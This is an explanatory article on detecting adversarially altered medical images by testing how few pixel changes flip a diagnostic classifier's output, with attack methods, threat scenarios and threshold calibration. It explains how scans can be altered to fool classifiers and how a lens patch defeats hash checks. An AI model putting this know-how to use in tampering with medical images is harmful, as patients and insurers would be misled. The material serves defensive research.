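# Detecting adversarial medical images by testing whether a few pixel changes reverse the classification

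## Adversarial medical images and what a detector must decide

An adversarial medical image is a scan or photograph that somebody has slightly altered to make a diagnostic classifier give a wrong answer. The classifier is a neural network that assigns the image to a class, such as healthy or diseased. The altered image usually looks like the original to a doctor, so researchers have built detectors, programs that try to catch such images before anyone acts on the classifier's output. One detector, the reversal test, searches for a few pixel changes that flip the classifier's output and treats the image as suspicious if the output flips easily.

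### From pixels to a confidence

A digital image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel for an X-ray and three for a colour photograph of skin or retina. Layers of arithmetic reduce the grid to one raw score per class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Logits have no fixed scale, so a last step turns them into probabilities. For several mutually exclusive classes that step is the softmax, which Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, write as

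$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. For a yes-or-no question a network often has a single logit $z$. The sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, then gives the probability of disease, and the usual rule reads anything above 0.5 as "diseased".

Chest X-ray systems often make many yes-or-no decisions at once. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that had 15 disease outputs and tuned a separate threshold for each output. In such a system, an output with a probability of, say, 0.2 can be exactly at its decision threshold.

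Confidence is the probability the classifier gives to the class it predicts. Margin is the difference between that class's logit and the next-highest logit. Neither is the probability that the diagnosis is right. With two classes, confidence and margin determine each other. A margin $m$ gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so a margin of 0 means 50%, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 5 means more than 99%. With more classes, confidence also depends on the remaining logits, so a margin of 1 in a four-class problem can correspond to any confidence from about 48% to 73%. Images with a margin of 0 form the decision boundary, which an image must cross for its predicted class to change.

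### Three measures of a small change

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an adversarial image as $\hat{x} = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the clean image and $\delta$ the change. The classifier's answer for $\hat{x}$ must differ from the true label, and the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ must stay below a limit $\epsilon$. The limit is a substitute for requiring that the image still show the same disease, which nobody can write as a formula. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) accordingly classes the removal of disease signs from a scan as a different kind of tampering.

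Altering an image to fool a classifier may also change what the image shows. Pal and colleagues altered X-rays with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and had a clinician compare the results with the originals in a preliminary check. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in a one-disease task but for only 73.8% in the multi-disease task. It is hard to maintain that the remaining quarter or so of the multi-disease images still show the same thing.

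Distance has three common measures. L0 is the number of pixels that changed. L2 is the overall size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. The table gives all three for a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
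| Every pixel by one grey level (1/255) | 50,176 | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| One pixel by 88% of the full range | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Five pixels from black to white | 5 | 2.24 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same L2 size but spread the change differently. The first is a dense attack, which changes nearly all pixels by very little, and the second is a sparse attack, which changes a few pixels, each possibly by a lot. Dense attacks dominate the medical literature and have tended to do more damage. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* reports in its related-work summary that, on lung scans from the NLST dataset, a dense attack cut a classifier's accuracy by 36% and a one-pixel attack by only 2–3%.

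### The standard attacks, and where they stop

Most attacks use the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and often trains a substitute network, called a surrogate, hoping that images made to fool the surrogate will also fool the target.

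The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel up or down by the full allowance $\epsilon$ in a single step, in whichever direction raises the error. It doesn't take the decision boundary into account, so the image may fall short of the boundary or land well beyond it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps from a random start and pulls back any pixel that moves more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. The steps keep increasing the error after the predicted class changes, so the image usually ends up deep inside the wrong class.

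DeepFool treats the decision boundary near the image as flat, moves the image to the closest point on it, and repeats until the class changes, which leaves the image just past the boundary.

The Carlini-Wagner attack can do either. It works on the logits and pushes down the quantity

$$\max\left(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $y$ is the true class. The first term is the true class's lead over its best rival, and it reaches zero at the boundary. The setting $\kappa$ fixes how large a lead the wrong class must gain before the pressure ends. With $\kappa = 0$ the attack has no reason to go past the boundary; a larger $\kappa$ drives the image further in. An attacker therefore has some choice over the margin of the finished image, a choice that matters a good deal to a detector that measures how easily the output flips.

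### How easily diagnostic classifiers fail

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) established the weakness using three classifiers trained on public data: one for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one for collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in skin photographs. All three were versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The team then attacked them with 20 steps of PGD, using an $\epsilon$ of 0.02. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy, then average confidence.

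| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0%, 90.4% | 94.9%, 96.1% | 87.6%, 94.1% |
| White-box PGD | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| Black-box PGD | 0.01%, 90.9% | 15.1%, 92.6% | 37.9%, 92.0% |

Under the white-box attack, the classifiers were wrong every time, and their confidence was higher than on clean images. A detector that flags only low-confidence outputs would have missed practically all of these images.

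Ma and colleagues repeated the three tasks to find how small a change could fool the classifier. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255, PGD and Carlini-Wagner brought accuracy below 0.5% on all three datasets. FGSM, which takes only one step, left 30% accuracy on the skin images. Attacks also left lower accuracy on tasks with more classes. With a limit of 0.3/255, FGSM left 16% accuracy on a two-class chest X-ray task and 3% on a four-class one.

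The paper's conclusion that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs is less well supported. The figure it cites for photographs, above 8/255, comes from attacks that had to produce one particular wrong class, while its own attacks could produce any wrong class. Its chest X-ray classifier also performed poorly on clean images, with an AUC of 0.61 despite 94% accuracy. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random diseased image scores higher than a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a wide gap between accuracy and AUC suggests that most of the accuracy came from one class being far more common.

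Ma and colleagues attribute the fragility of medical image classifiers mainly to networks too large for their task, in which the error rises steeply around every clean image. If they are right, the classification of clean medical images is also easy to reverse, which is a problem for any detector that relies on it being hard to reverse. However, they measured changes spread across many pixels, and a search limited to a few pixels may behave differently.

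White-box access is a generous assumption. Bortsova and colleagues tested an attacker who could neither read the target's weights nor send it test images, and had to work through a surrogate network. The attack's success depended on how similar the two networks were. For diabetic eye disease, when target and surrogate shared an architecture, the attack reduced the target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00 if both started from ImageNet weights, and from 0.86 to 0.44 if both started from random weights. In tissue slides, however, attacks transferred better between randomly initialized networks. Training the surrogate on different patients weakened the attack. For the randomly initialized eye networks, the AUC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56, and to 0.75 when the surrogate also had only half as much training data.

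As a control, the same team shuffled each adversarial pattern across the image, which kept its size but destroyed its arrangement. The eye classifier's AUC stayed at 0.85, so the damage came from where the changes fell.

Newer networks are also vulnerable. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) tested malaria classifiers small enough for a portable microscope. The accuracy of a compressed Swin-Tiny, a transformer network, fell from about 98% on clean cell images to 0% under white-box PGD, but was 81% against adversarial images made on a surrogate network. Pal and colleagues report mixed results for chest X-rays. The AUC of their multi-disease DenseNet fell from 0.83 to between 0.52 and 0.56 under FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, which is close to guessing. Their ResNet for a single lung condition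 fell only from 0.76 to 0.75 under PGD. Studies usually find that networks are vulnerable, but the extent varies with the network, the task and the attacker's access.

### Who could alter a scan, and where

The people with a motive to alter medical images mostly work inside the health system. Finlayson and colleagues describe several hypothetical cases. A dermatologist who is paid per operation could add noise to skin photographs so that an insurer's classifier approves surgery. An insurer that must pay for eye surgery after a positive reading could alter mildly positive retinal images so that they are classified as negative. A company running a cancer drug trial could alter the chest scans that a classifier uses to measure tumours. Finlayson and colleagues add that a careful fraudster would pick borderline cases, where specialists already disagree and human review rarely settles the question.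 A classifier is also likely to have low confidence on these images when they are unaltered.

An image passes from the scanner to the classifier through processing software, the hospital's picture archive and the network, and sometimes a cloud service. Pal and colleagues identify the processing systems and the transfers between systems as places where images could be tampered with. Insiders already have access to much of this path, but outsiders need to breach it. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. This exposure points to weak protection, although being able to read an image on an open server does not mean being able to replace it.

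A hash can expose some altered images without a detector. Finlayson and colleagues propose that the scanner store a hash of each image, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if any pixel changes, and that the hospital check it just before classification. They also describe a way around this check. A patterned patch stuck on the camera lens alters the picture before the camera records it, so the fingerprint still matches. They tested patches digitally, not on a real lens, and accuracy fell below 1% with white-box access and below 10% without it.

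### The detector's decision

A detector usually sits directly in front of the classifier. It receives one image, with no clean original for comparison, and must decide whether that image is clean or adversarial, not whether the diagnosis is correct. The skin classifier of Finlayson and colleagues misclassified about 12% of clean images. A detector that flagged those images as adversarial would be raising false alarms, even if a second look at them might be useful.

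Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each image and flag the image when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial images flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean images flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. Some papers combine the two rates into a single accuracy, which depends on the mix of clean and adversarial images in the test set. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* reports this kind of accuracy, which rose on cancer scans as the perturbations grew larger.

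The AUC measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Ma and colleagues trained detectors on the classifier's internal features and reached AUCs above 0.98 against all four attacks they tried, on all three datasets. These results are limited because the skin test set held only 107 images and the attacks targeted only the classifier. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and designs images to evade it, is harder to defend against. Ma and colleagues also expect that attacks confined to the diseased region might leave features much closer to normal.

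A detector with a high AUC can still be only modestly useful in a clinic. Suppose the suspicion scores of clean and adversarial images follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.98. If the hospital tolerates a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector catches about 72% of adversarial images. Among 10,000 scans, ten of them adversarial, it would catch about seven, miss three and flag about 100 clean scans.

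## The reversal test step by step

The reversal test computes a suspicion score by running a sparse attack on the incoming image. The true diagnosis is unknown, so the test attacks the class the classifier predicts. The procedure is the same for clean and adversarial images.

### The search problem

Let $x$ be the incoming image, $f$ the classifier and $c = f(x)$ the class it predicts. The operator fixes a pixel budget $k$ and a set of allowed pixel values, for instance anything from black to white. The test then looks for an image $x'$, made of allowed values, such that

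$$\|x' - x\|_0 \le k \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \neq c$$

where $\|x' - x\|_0$ is the L0 distance. A colour pixel counts once, however many of its three values change. The reversal count is the smallest number of pixels for which such an image exists:

$$r(x) = \min \{\, \|x' - x\|_0 : f(x') \neq f(x) \,\}$$

Trying every possibility is hopeless except in the smallest cases. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 12.8 million one-pixel variants and about $3 \times 10^{33}$ five-pixel variants. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, class the problem as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always finds the smallest set of pixels. The test therefore samples the possibilities:

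```
REVERSAL-TEST(image x, classifier f, budget K, allowed values V, limit Q)
    c ← f(x)
    queries ← 1
    for k = 1, 2, ..., K:
        start a search over sets of k pixels with values in V
        repeat up to Q times:
            x' ← next candidate from the search
            queries ← queries + 1
            if f(x') ≠ c:
                return flipped, k, queries, f(x')
    return not flipped, "more than K", queries, none
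```

The output shows whether the class flipped, how many pixels that took, how many queries the search used and what the new class was. A query is one run of the classifier on one altered image. The search tries a larger set of pixels only after a smaller set has failed, so the size of the first set that flips the class is an estimate of the reversal count. This estimate can be too high, because the search may have missed a smaller set, but it can't be too low. An operator who only needs a yes or no can skip the loop and search with the maximum number of pixels allowed.

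The pseudocode leaves open where the next candidate comes from, and the search methods differ mainly in that.

### Differential evolution

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) used differential evolution, which improves a population of candidates by recombining them. The method requires only the classifier's probabilities. Each candidate is a list of numbers that describes a change to the image. Changing one greyscale pixel takes three numbers (row, column and brightness), changing one colour pixel takes five, and changing five colour pixels takes 25.

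Su and colleagues started with 400 candidates. They spread the coordinates evenly over the image and drew the colour values from a bell curve centred on mid-grey. In each generation every candidate, now called a parent, competes with one child. The child comes from three other candidates $u$, $v$ and $w$, picked at random:

$$\text{child} = u + 0.5\,(v - w)$$

Suppose a two-class classifier gives a greyscale chest X-ray a 0.71 probability of pneumonia. One contest in the first generation might look like this:

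| Candidate | Row | Column | Brightness | Probability of pneumonia after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 60 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| $u$ | 120 | 84 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| $v$ | 130 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| $w$ | 110 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Child | 130 | 94 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

The child's row is 120 + 0.5 × (130 − 110) = 130, and the same formula gives its column and brightness. The child lowers the probability of pneumonia further than its parent does, so it replaces the parent. If it had done worse, the parent would have stayed. The test compares each of the other 399 parents with its own child in the same way, so the generation uses 400 queries. The test can stop as soon as any candidate brings the probability below 0.5.

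Early on, the candidates are far apart, so $v - w$ is large and the children are spread across the image. As the surviving candidates cluster around promising pixels, the differences shrink and the search makes finer adjustments. Su and colleagues allowed at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries.

The search keeps candidates that lower the probability without flipping the class, which matters because changing a single pixel can lower the probability sharply and still fail. *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2020) shows one failed change that cut a network's confidence from 99% to 52%. Vargas and Su also found that a successful change often still worked when moved to one of the eight adjacent pixels, but rarely when moved to a random pixel. They attribute this to the network's layers processing small overlapping patches, so that neighbouring pixels enter many of the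 same calculations. If they are right, a candidate close to a vulnerable pixel will often lower the probability already, and the search can improve on it.

The test takes less computation than an attack aimed at one particular wrong class, because any change of class is enough. Su and colleagues compared one-pixel searches with and without a target class on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. Separate searches towards each of the nine other classes flipped 23%, 32% and 30% of the images on three networks. A single search with no target flipped 23%, 35% and 31%.

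The advantage of differential evolution over random search is less certain. On a noisier version of CIFAR-10, differential evolution flipped 64–72% of the images and random search flipped 16–50%, depending on the network. But the paper lists 100 random search tries per image in one sentence and 80,000 in another, so the comparison may not have been fair.

Software defaults can weaken the test considerably. The one-pixel search in Torchattacks, a library of attacks, defaults to 10 candidates and 10 generations, or roughly 100 queries, while Su and colleagues allowed 40,000. If an image's classification survives the default search, that is only weak evidence that a few pixel changes cannot reverse it.

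### Mapping many vulnerable pixels

Ordinary differential evolution tends to converge on one or two pixels, which is enough to show that a flip exists but not how many single pixels would each flip the image. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, changed the selection step to find more of them. Their method, VrdAttack, divides each candidate's score $F_i$ by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

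$$F'_i = \frac{F_i}{\sum_j s(d_{ij})}, \qquad s(d) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{R}\right)$$

Here $F_i$ is one minus the probability of the original class, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two candidates, and $R$ is a radius, which Zhao and colleagues set to 4 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 6 for ImageNet. The sum includes the candidate itself, at distance zero, so a candidate with no neighbours keeps its full score.

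If two candidates both score 0.5 and lie 2 pixels apart, and the radius is 4, each has a crowding sum of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and an adjusted score of 0.33. An isolated candidate with a score of 0.4 therefore ranks above both. In every generation, VrdAttack pools parents and children and discards the half with the lower adjusted scores, but always keeps the candidate with the best original score. This keeps the population spread out. At the end, the method checks which candidates in the population flip the class.

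On CIFAR-10, VrdAttack found an average of 37 to 42 pixels per flippable image that could each flip the class alone. Ten separate runs of the original one-pixel attack found one to three and took about nine times as long.

Zhao and colleagues built VrdAttack to study networks and did not try it as a detector. The number of vulnerable pixels could still serve as a suspicion score. An image that flips when one specific pixel is changed and an image that flips when any one of forty pixels is changed both have a reversal count of 1, but the number of vulnerable pixels would distinguish them.

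### Greedy search by gradient

A detector that can compute gradients can use them to choose which pixels to change. GreedyFool, the attack by Dong and colleagues, works in two stages. A reversal test that uses it replaces the true class in its formulas with the predicted class.

The first stage computes the gradient of the margin, which estimates how strongly each pixel affects the predicted class's lead. It adds the pixel with the largest gradient to a list and shifts the value of every listed pixel in the direction that reduces the margin. Then it computes a new gradient for the altered image and repeats the process until the predicted class changes. When the limit on each pixel's change is tight, it adds several pixels per round to save time.

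The second stage removes unnecessary pixel changes. It restores the pixel with the smallest change to its original value, rescales the remaining changes, and checks whether the classification still flips. If it does, the pixel keeps its original value. Without this stage, the reversal count would be too high. In a test on ImageNet that limited each pixel to a change of 10 grey levels out of 255, this stage cut the median count from 188 pixels to 161.

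GreedyFool also has a component that steers an attacker's changes towards places where people are unlikely to notice them. A reversal test should leave this component out, because nobody looks at the altered copy. In the same test as above, including it raised the median from 161 pixels to 222.5.

A gradient search is unreliable when a pixel jumps from black to white, because a gradient describes only very small changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. On five ImageNet networks it was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the predicted size of the effect was useless.

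The paper's remedy, called GRS, starts from $k$ random pixels. At each step it swaps some of them for others, favouring new pixels with large gradients and dropping those that seem to contribute little. The sign of the gradient determines whether each new pixel is set to the bottom or top of its range. GRS then runs the classifier and keeps the swap only if the result has improved. When the researchers made GRS accept every swap, the share of images whose classification it failed to reverse rose by between 9 and 29 percentage points.

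A simplified calculation in the same paper shows how much checking each step speeds up the search. It assumes an image of 1,024 pixels, 50 of them useful, and a search that may change 20 pixels and needs 10 of the useful ones. A search that moves at random and accepts every step succeeds about once in 70 million steps, while one that proposes random swaps but keeps only improvements needs about 300. Differential evolution has the same safeguard, because a child replaces its parent only if it scores better.

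*GreedyPixel* (2025) describes a search that falls between the two approaches. It goes through the pixels in order of priority and tries every combination of raising or lowering each channel by a fixed amount, which takes 2 queries per pixel in greyscale and 8 in colour. One pass over a 224-by-224 image would take about 100,000 queries in greyscale and 400,000 in colour. The search normally continues until the classification flips or the queries run out, and it does poorly with a small fixed budget. When limited to five pixels on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it left 61% of images correctly classified, compared with 6% for GRS.

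### Cost and access

The table compares the searches. The larger images are 224 by 224 pixels for VrdAttack, 227 by 227 for Su and colleagues, and 299 by 299 for GreedyFool.

| Search | Needs | Cost per 32×32 image | Cost per larger image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel evolution, Su and colleagues | Probabilities | 12,400–20,000 queries on average | 25,600 queries on average |
| VrdAttack, Zhao and colleagues | Probabilities | 20,000 queries, 4–5 seconds | 80,000 queries, 48–101 seconds |
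| Every pixel in turn, Zhao and colleagues | Probabilities | 40,960 queries, about 8 seconds | Over 2 million queries |
| GreedyFool, Dong and colleagues | Gradients | 0.1 seconds | 5 seconds |
| GRS, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* | Gradients | Up to 10,000 steps, about 0.15 seconds | Up to 10,000 steps |

The times come from different hardware and networks, so only the large differences are meaningful. A gradient step also takes about three times as much computation as a query, because the network has to run backwards as well as forwards. The averages from Su and colleagues overstate what is needed just to reverse a classification, because their searches on the small images aimed at a chosen class and continued until its probability exceeded 90%, well past the point where the class flipped.

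VrdAttack took 101 seconds per image on a ResNet-50. At that speed, a hospital would need almost 12 days to check 10,000 scans on one graphics card.

A hospital that runs its own classifier can compute gradients, even if an attacker can't. With a commercial system that returns only probabilities, the operator has to use differential evolution or a similar method. If the system returns only a class name, differential evolution can't rank the candidates until one flips the class, because all the earlier ones score the same.

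### Settings that change the result

The right pixel budget depends on the image size. One pixel is about 0.1% of a 32-by-32 image but 0.002% of a 224-by-224 image. With VrdAttack, changing one pixel flipped the classification of 28–60% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network, but only 11–12% of ImageNet images. With GreedyFool and no limit on the size of the change, the median image needed 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet. The networks and the number of classes also differed, so resolution does not explain the whole gap. Still, a budget taken from a CIFAR-10 paper will probably be too small for a medical scan.

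Larger images also have more pixels to search. Su and colleagues used the same number of queries for images with 50 times as many pixels, and flipped the classification of about 16% of 105 ImageNet photographs. Some of the others may have needed a longer search.

Hospitals usually shrink scans before classification. The test should alter the version that enters the network, because a change to a single pixel in the full-size scan mostly disappears when the software averages that pixel with its neighbours.

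Greyscale images take less computation to search than colour images because the search sets three numbers per pixel instead of five. However, many X-ray classifiers began as colour networks and receive the same greyscale picture in all three channels. If the search can change the channels separately, it can put a bright red dot on an X-ray, which no scanner would produce. Changing the channels separately also makes flips easier, so the search should change all three together.

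Tightly limiting how much each pixel can change greatly increases the number of pixels needed to reverse a classification. For GreedyFool on CIFAR-10, the median number of changed pixels rose from 4 with no limit to 8 with a limit of 100 grey levels and 34 with a limit of 10. On ImageNet, the corresponding medians were 27, 41 and 222.5. In the one-pixel attacks of Su and colleagues, each channel of the changed pixel moved by 123 to 158 levels on average, so a one-pixel test with a tight limit would rarely reverse a classification.

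An operator can also limit the search to part of the image. In a mammogram shrunk to a few hundred pixels across, a speck of calcium may be no larger than one pixel, so a change inside the breast could plausibly add or remove real evidence of disease. A flip caused by a pixel in the empty background would be harder to explain this way. Such flips are common in photographs. Zhao and colleagues found vulnerable background pixels in 61–67% of the flippable CIFAR-10 images. However, 60–71% of all vulnerable pixels were on the object, so a search limited to the background would miss many reversals.

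The shape of the changed area matters as well as the number of pixels. Zhao and colleagues changed small square patches instead of scattered pixels. Changing a 4 by 4 pixel patch flipped a ResNet-50's classification of 28% of ImageNet images, compared with 11% for a single pixel.

With two classes, the search has only one boundary to cross and always ends in the other class. With more classes, it can cross whichever boundary is nearest, and the class it reaches carries some information. For the chest X-ray systems with 15 separate yes-or-no outputs, the test should treat each finding as its own two-class problem with its own decision threshold, pushing the probability down if the finding is positive and up if it is negative. If a flip in any of the 15 outputs counted, the most fragile output would determine nearly every result.

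### What a failed search means

If the search finds a reversal, running the classifier on the altered image confirms it. A reversal may still exist if the search fails, because a different search method or different settings might have found one.

Different searches miss different images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared GRS with a combination of three other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using an ordinary ResNet-50 and a budget of 20 pixels. GRS flipped 26 images that the combination missed, and the combination flipped 22 that GRS missed. The gap can be much wider, as it was for a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist a particular gradient-based attack. With the same pixel budget, that attack left at least 80% of the images correctly classified, while a random search that ignored gradients left 61%. An operator who relied on the gradient attack alone would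 overestimate how hard the images are to flip.

At 32 by 32 pixels, one-pixel searches seem to miss few of the images that a one-pixel change can flip. Zhao and colleagues ran a small separate search at every pixel of their CIFAR-10 images and flipped the classification of 28.5%, 32.1% and 60.0% of the images on three networks. VrdAttack flipped 28.4%, 32.6% and 60.2% with half the queries. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the check at 224 by 224 because of the computation required.

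Most of these searches also start from random numbers, so a second run on the same image may end differently, and a scan that passed the first time could fail the second. To prevent this, a detector should fix the random seed, or run several searches and keep the result that reversed the classification most easily.

### From search result to decision

None of the works on these searches sets a detection threshold, so the decision rules rest on general statistical reasoning. The operator has three obvious options: flagging an image if its classification flips after at most $k$ pixel changes, if its reversal count is at most a threshold $\tau$, or if the search needed no more than a certain number of queries.

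The first rule is a special case of the second with the threshold chosen in advance. It takes the least computation because it needs only one search at one pixel budget, but it fails if the budget is too large. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, GRS left 6% of images correctly classified with five pixels and 0.1% with ten. At ten pixels almost every clean image flips, so a flip doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the image.

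The reversal count ranks images, so the operator can pick the threshold afterwards. But the count is a whole number, which limits the false alarm rates the operator can choose from. GreedyFool flipped the classification of 12% of clean CIFAR-10 test images with one pixel, 29% with two and 56% with five. The count rule would have had those false alarm rates on that network. Even the strictest threshold, one pixel, would give 12%, so the operator could not get a rate of 5%.

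The number of queries is a finer measure and can separate images with the same number of changed pixels. It is also noisier, because it depends on the random start and on how often the search checks for a flip.

Setting the threshold requires only clean images. The operator collects $n$ of them from the same scanners, runs the test on each with every setting frozen, and ranks them from easiest to hardest to flip. Images that never flip go last. For a chosen false alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

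$$m = \lfloor \alpha\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

counting from the easiest, where the brackets mean rounding down. The detector flags any new image that flips at least as easily. If the new image is clean and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. Its chance of landing among the $m$ easiest is therefore $m/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$.

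Suppose a hospital has 1,000 clean chest X-rays and accepts a false alarm rate of 5%, so it can flag $m = 50$ of them. Of these images, 12 flip with one pixel, 21 need two and 30 need three. A threshold of two pixels flags 33 images (3.3%), and a threshold of three flags 63 (6.3%). To reach 50, the hospital can flag the 33 images that flip with one or two pixels, plus the 17 three-pixel images that took the fewest queries.

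The 5% rate is an average over many possible sets of 1,000 images. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. A stricter target requires more images. With a target of 1%, fewer than 99 clean images give $m = 0$, so no threshold qualifies.

The clean set has to resemble daily work, including blurred scans, borderline cases and images that the classifier gets wrong, because the flip rate can vary widely with the type of image. In Su and colleagues' experiments, one-pixel changes flipped 64–72% of the noisier CIFAR-10 images, which included some that the networks had misclassified, but only 23–35% of the standard images that the networks classified correctly. The team had also retrained the networks in between, so image quality was not the only difference. A hospital that set its threshold on a tidy research collection could still get far more false alarms than it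 planned for.

Some classes may also flip more easily than others. Su and colleagues found that ships turned into aeroplanes much more often than the reverse. If positive findings are easier to flip than negative ones, a single threshold would produce most of its false alarms in patients with positive results. A separate threshold for each predicted class would prevent this, but each would need its own set of clean images.

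A hospital may want to flag an image only if it flips easily and also has low confidence. The false alarm rate is then the share of clean images that meet both conditions, which the hospital has to count directly. If each condition alone flags 5% of clean images, the two together could flag anywhere from 0% to 5%, depending on how much they overlap.

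## Why a low-confidence image flips easily

Low-confidence images and easily flipped images probably overlap a good deal, because confidence and ease of flipping both depend on the margin, the predicted class's lead over the other classes. When that lead is small, confidence is low, and a search only has to erase a small lead to change the class. How many pixels this takes also depends on how strongly individual pixels affect the margin.

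### A worked example with two classes

With two classes, a confidence of $p$ corresponds to a margin of

$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose that near the incoming image the margin is a linear function of the pixels, so each pixel has a fixed slope $w_i$ whatever the others do. The pixel's brightness $x_i$ is between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If the slope is positive, setting the pixel to black lowers the margin the most. If it is negative, white does. The largest reduction that one pixel can achieve, its effect, is therefore

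$$e_i = \begin{cases} w_i\,x_i & \text{if } w_i > 0 \\ |w_i|\,(1-x_i) & \text{if } w_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

In this linear model effects simply add up, so the best way to use $k$ pixels is to change the $k$ with the largest effects. The reversal count is the point at which their sum exceeds the margin:

$$r(x) = \min\{\,k : e_{(1)} + e_{(2)} + \dots + e_{(k)} > m\,\}$$

where $e_{(1)}$ is the largest effect, $e_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on.

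Take an X-ray whose largest effects are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, followed by several dozen pixels with an effect of 0.2 each.

| Confidence | Margin | Pixels needed | Sum of their effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.405 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 1.386 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 2.197 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 20 | 4.7 |

When the confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.99, an increase of less than a quarter, the margin more than triples. The search also uses the most influential pixels first, so each further pixel contributes less.

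With more than two classes, the classification reverses if any rival class overtakes the predicted one. Each rival has its own gap to the predicted class, and changing a pixel can close each gap by a different amount. The reversal count is the smallest number of pixels that lets any rival overtake the predicted class. The rival with the smallest gap doesn't always take the fewest pixels. If a rival is 0.8 behind and each pixel closes the gap by 0.1, overtaking takes nine pixels. A rival that is 1.0 behind takes only two if each pixel closes the gap by 0.6.

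For a yes-or-no output with its own decision threshold $t$, the relevant distance is

$$m = \left|\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right|$$

where $p$ is the probability of disease. With a threshold of 0.2, an output of 0.25 has a margin of only 0.29, and one pixel from the example would flip it. An output of 0.5 has a margin of 1.39 and would take four. A low-confidence flag for such a system should therefore respond to outputs near the decision threshold, wherever that is, and not to outputs near 0.5.

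### Where the linear model breaks down

The tests of GRS showed that a pixel's slope can predict poorly what happens when the pixel changes to black or white. CornerSearch, an attack that Croce and Hein (2019) introduced in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, avoids this problem by measuring the effects directly. It runs the classifier on every one-pixel change to an extreme value, testing two values for each greyscale pixel and eight for each colour pixel. It then ranks the changes by how much they favour each rival class.

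Changing two neighbouring pixels can lower the margin by more or less than the sum of their measured effects, because neighbouring pixels enter many of the same calculations. Suppose the pixels with effects of 0.5 and 0.4 are neighbours and together lower the margin by only 0.6 instead of 0.9. Flipping the X-ray with 0.80 confidence then takes five pixel changes rather than four.

Croce and Hein do not simply combine the $k$ highest-ranked changes. CornerSearch draws $k$ changes at random from the top $N$, choosing the change in position $i$ with probability

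$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}$$

and tries many such combinations. With $N = 100$, the top change is 199 times as likely to come up as the last. If effects added up exactly, the top $k$ would always be the best choice and there would be no reason to sample.

*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) also provides evidence that a linear approximation can be good enough to work with. It describes a fast sparse attack based on the observation that the decision boundary has low mean curvature, meaning that it is nearly flat on average. But the margin may not fall evenly as an image moves toward a flat boundary, so this evidence supports the geometry of the example more than its pixel counts.

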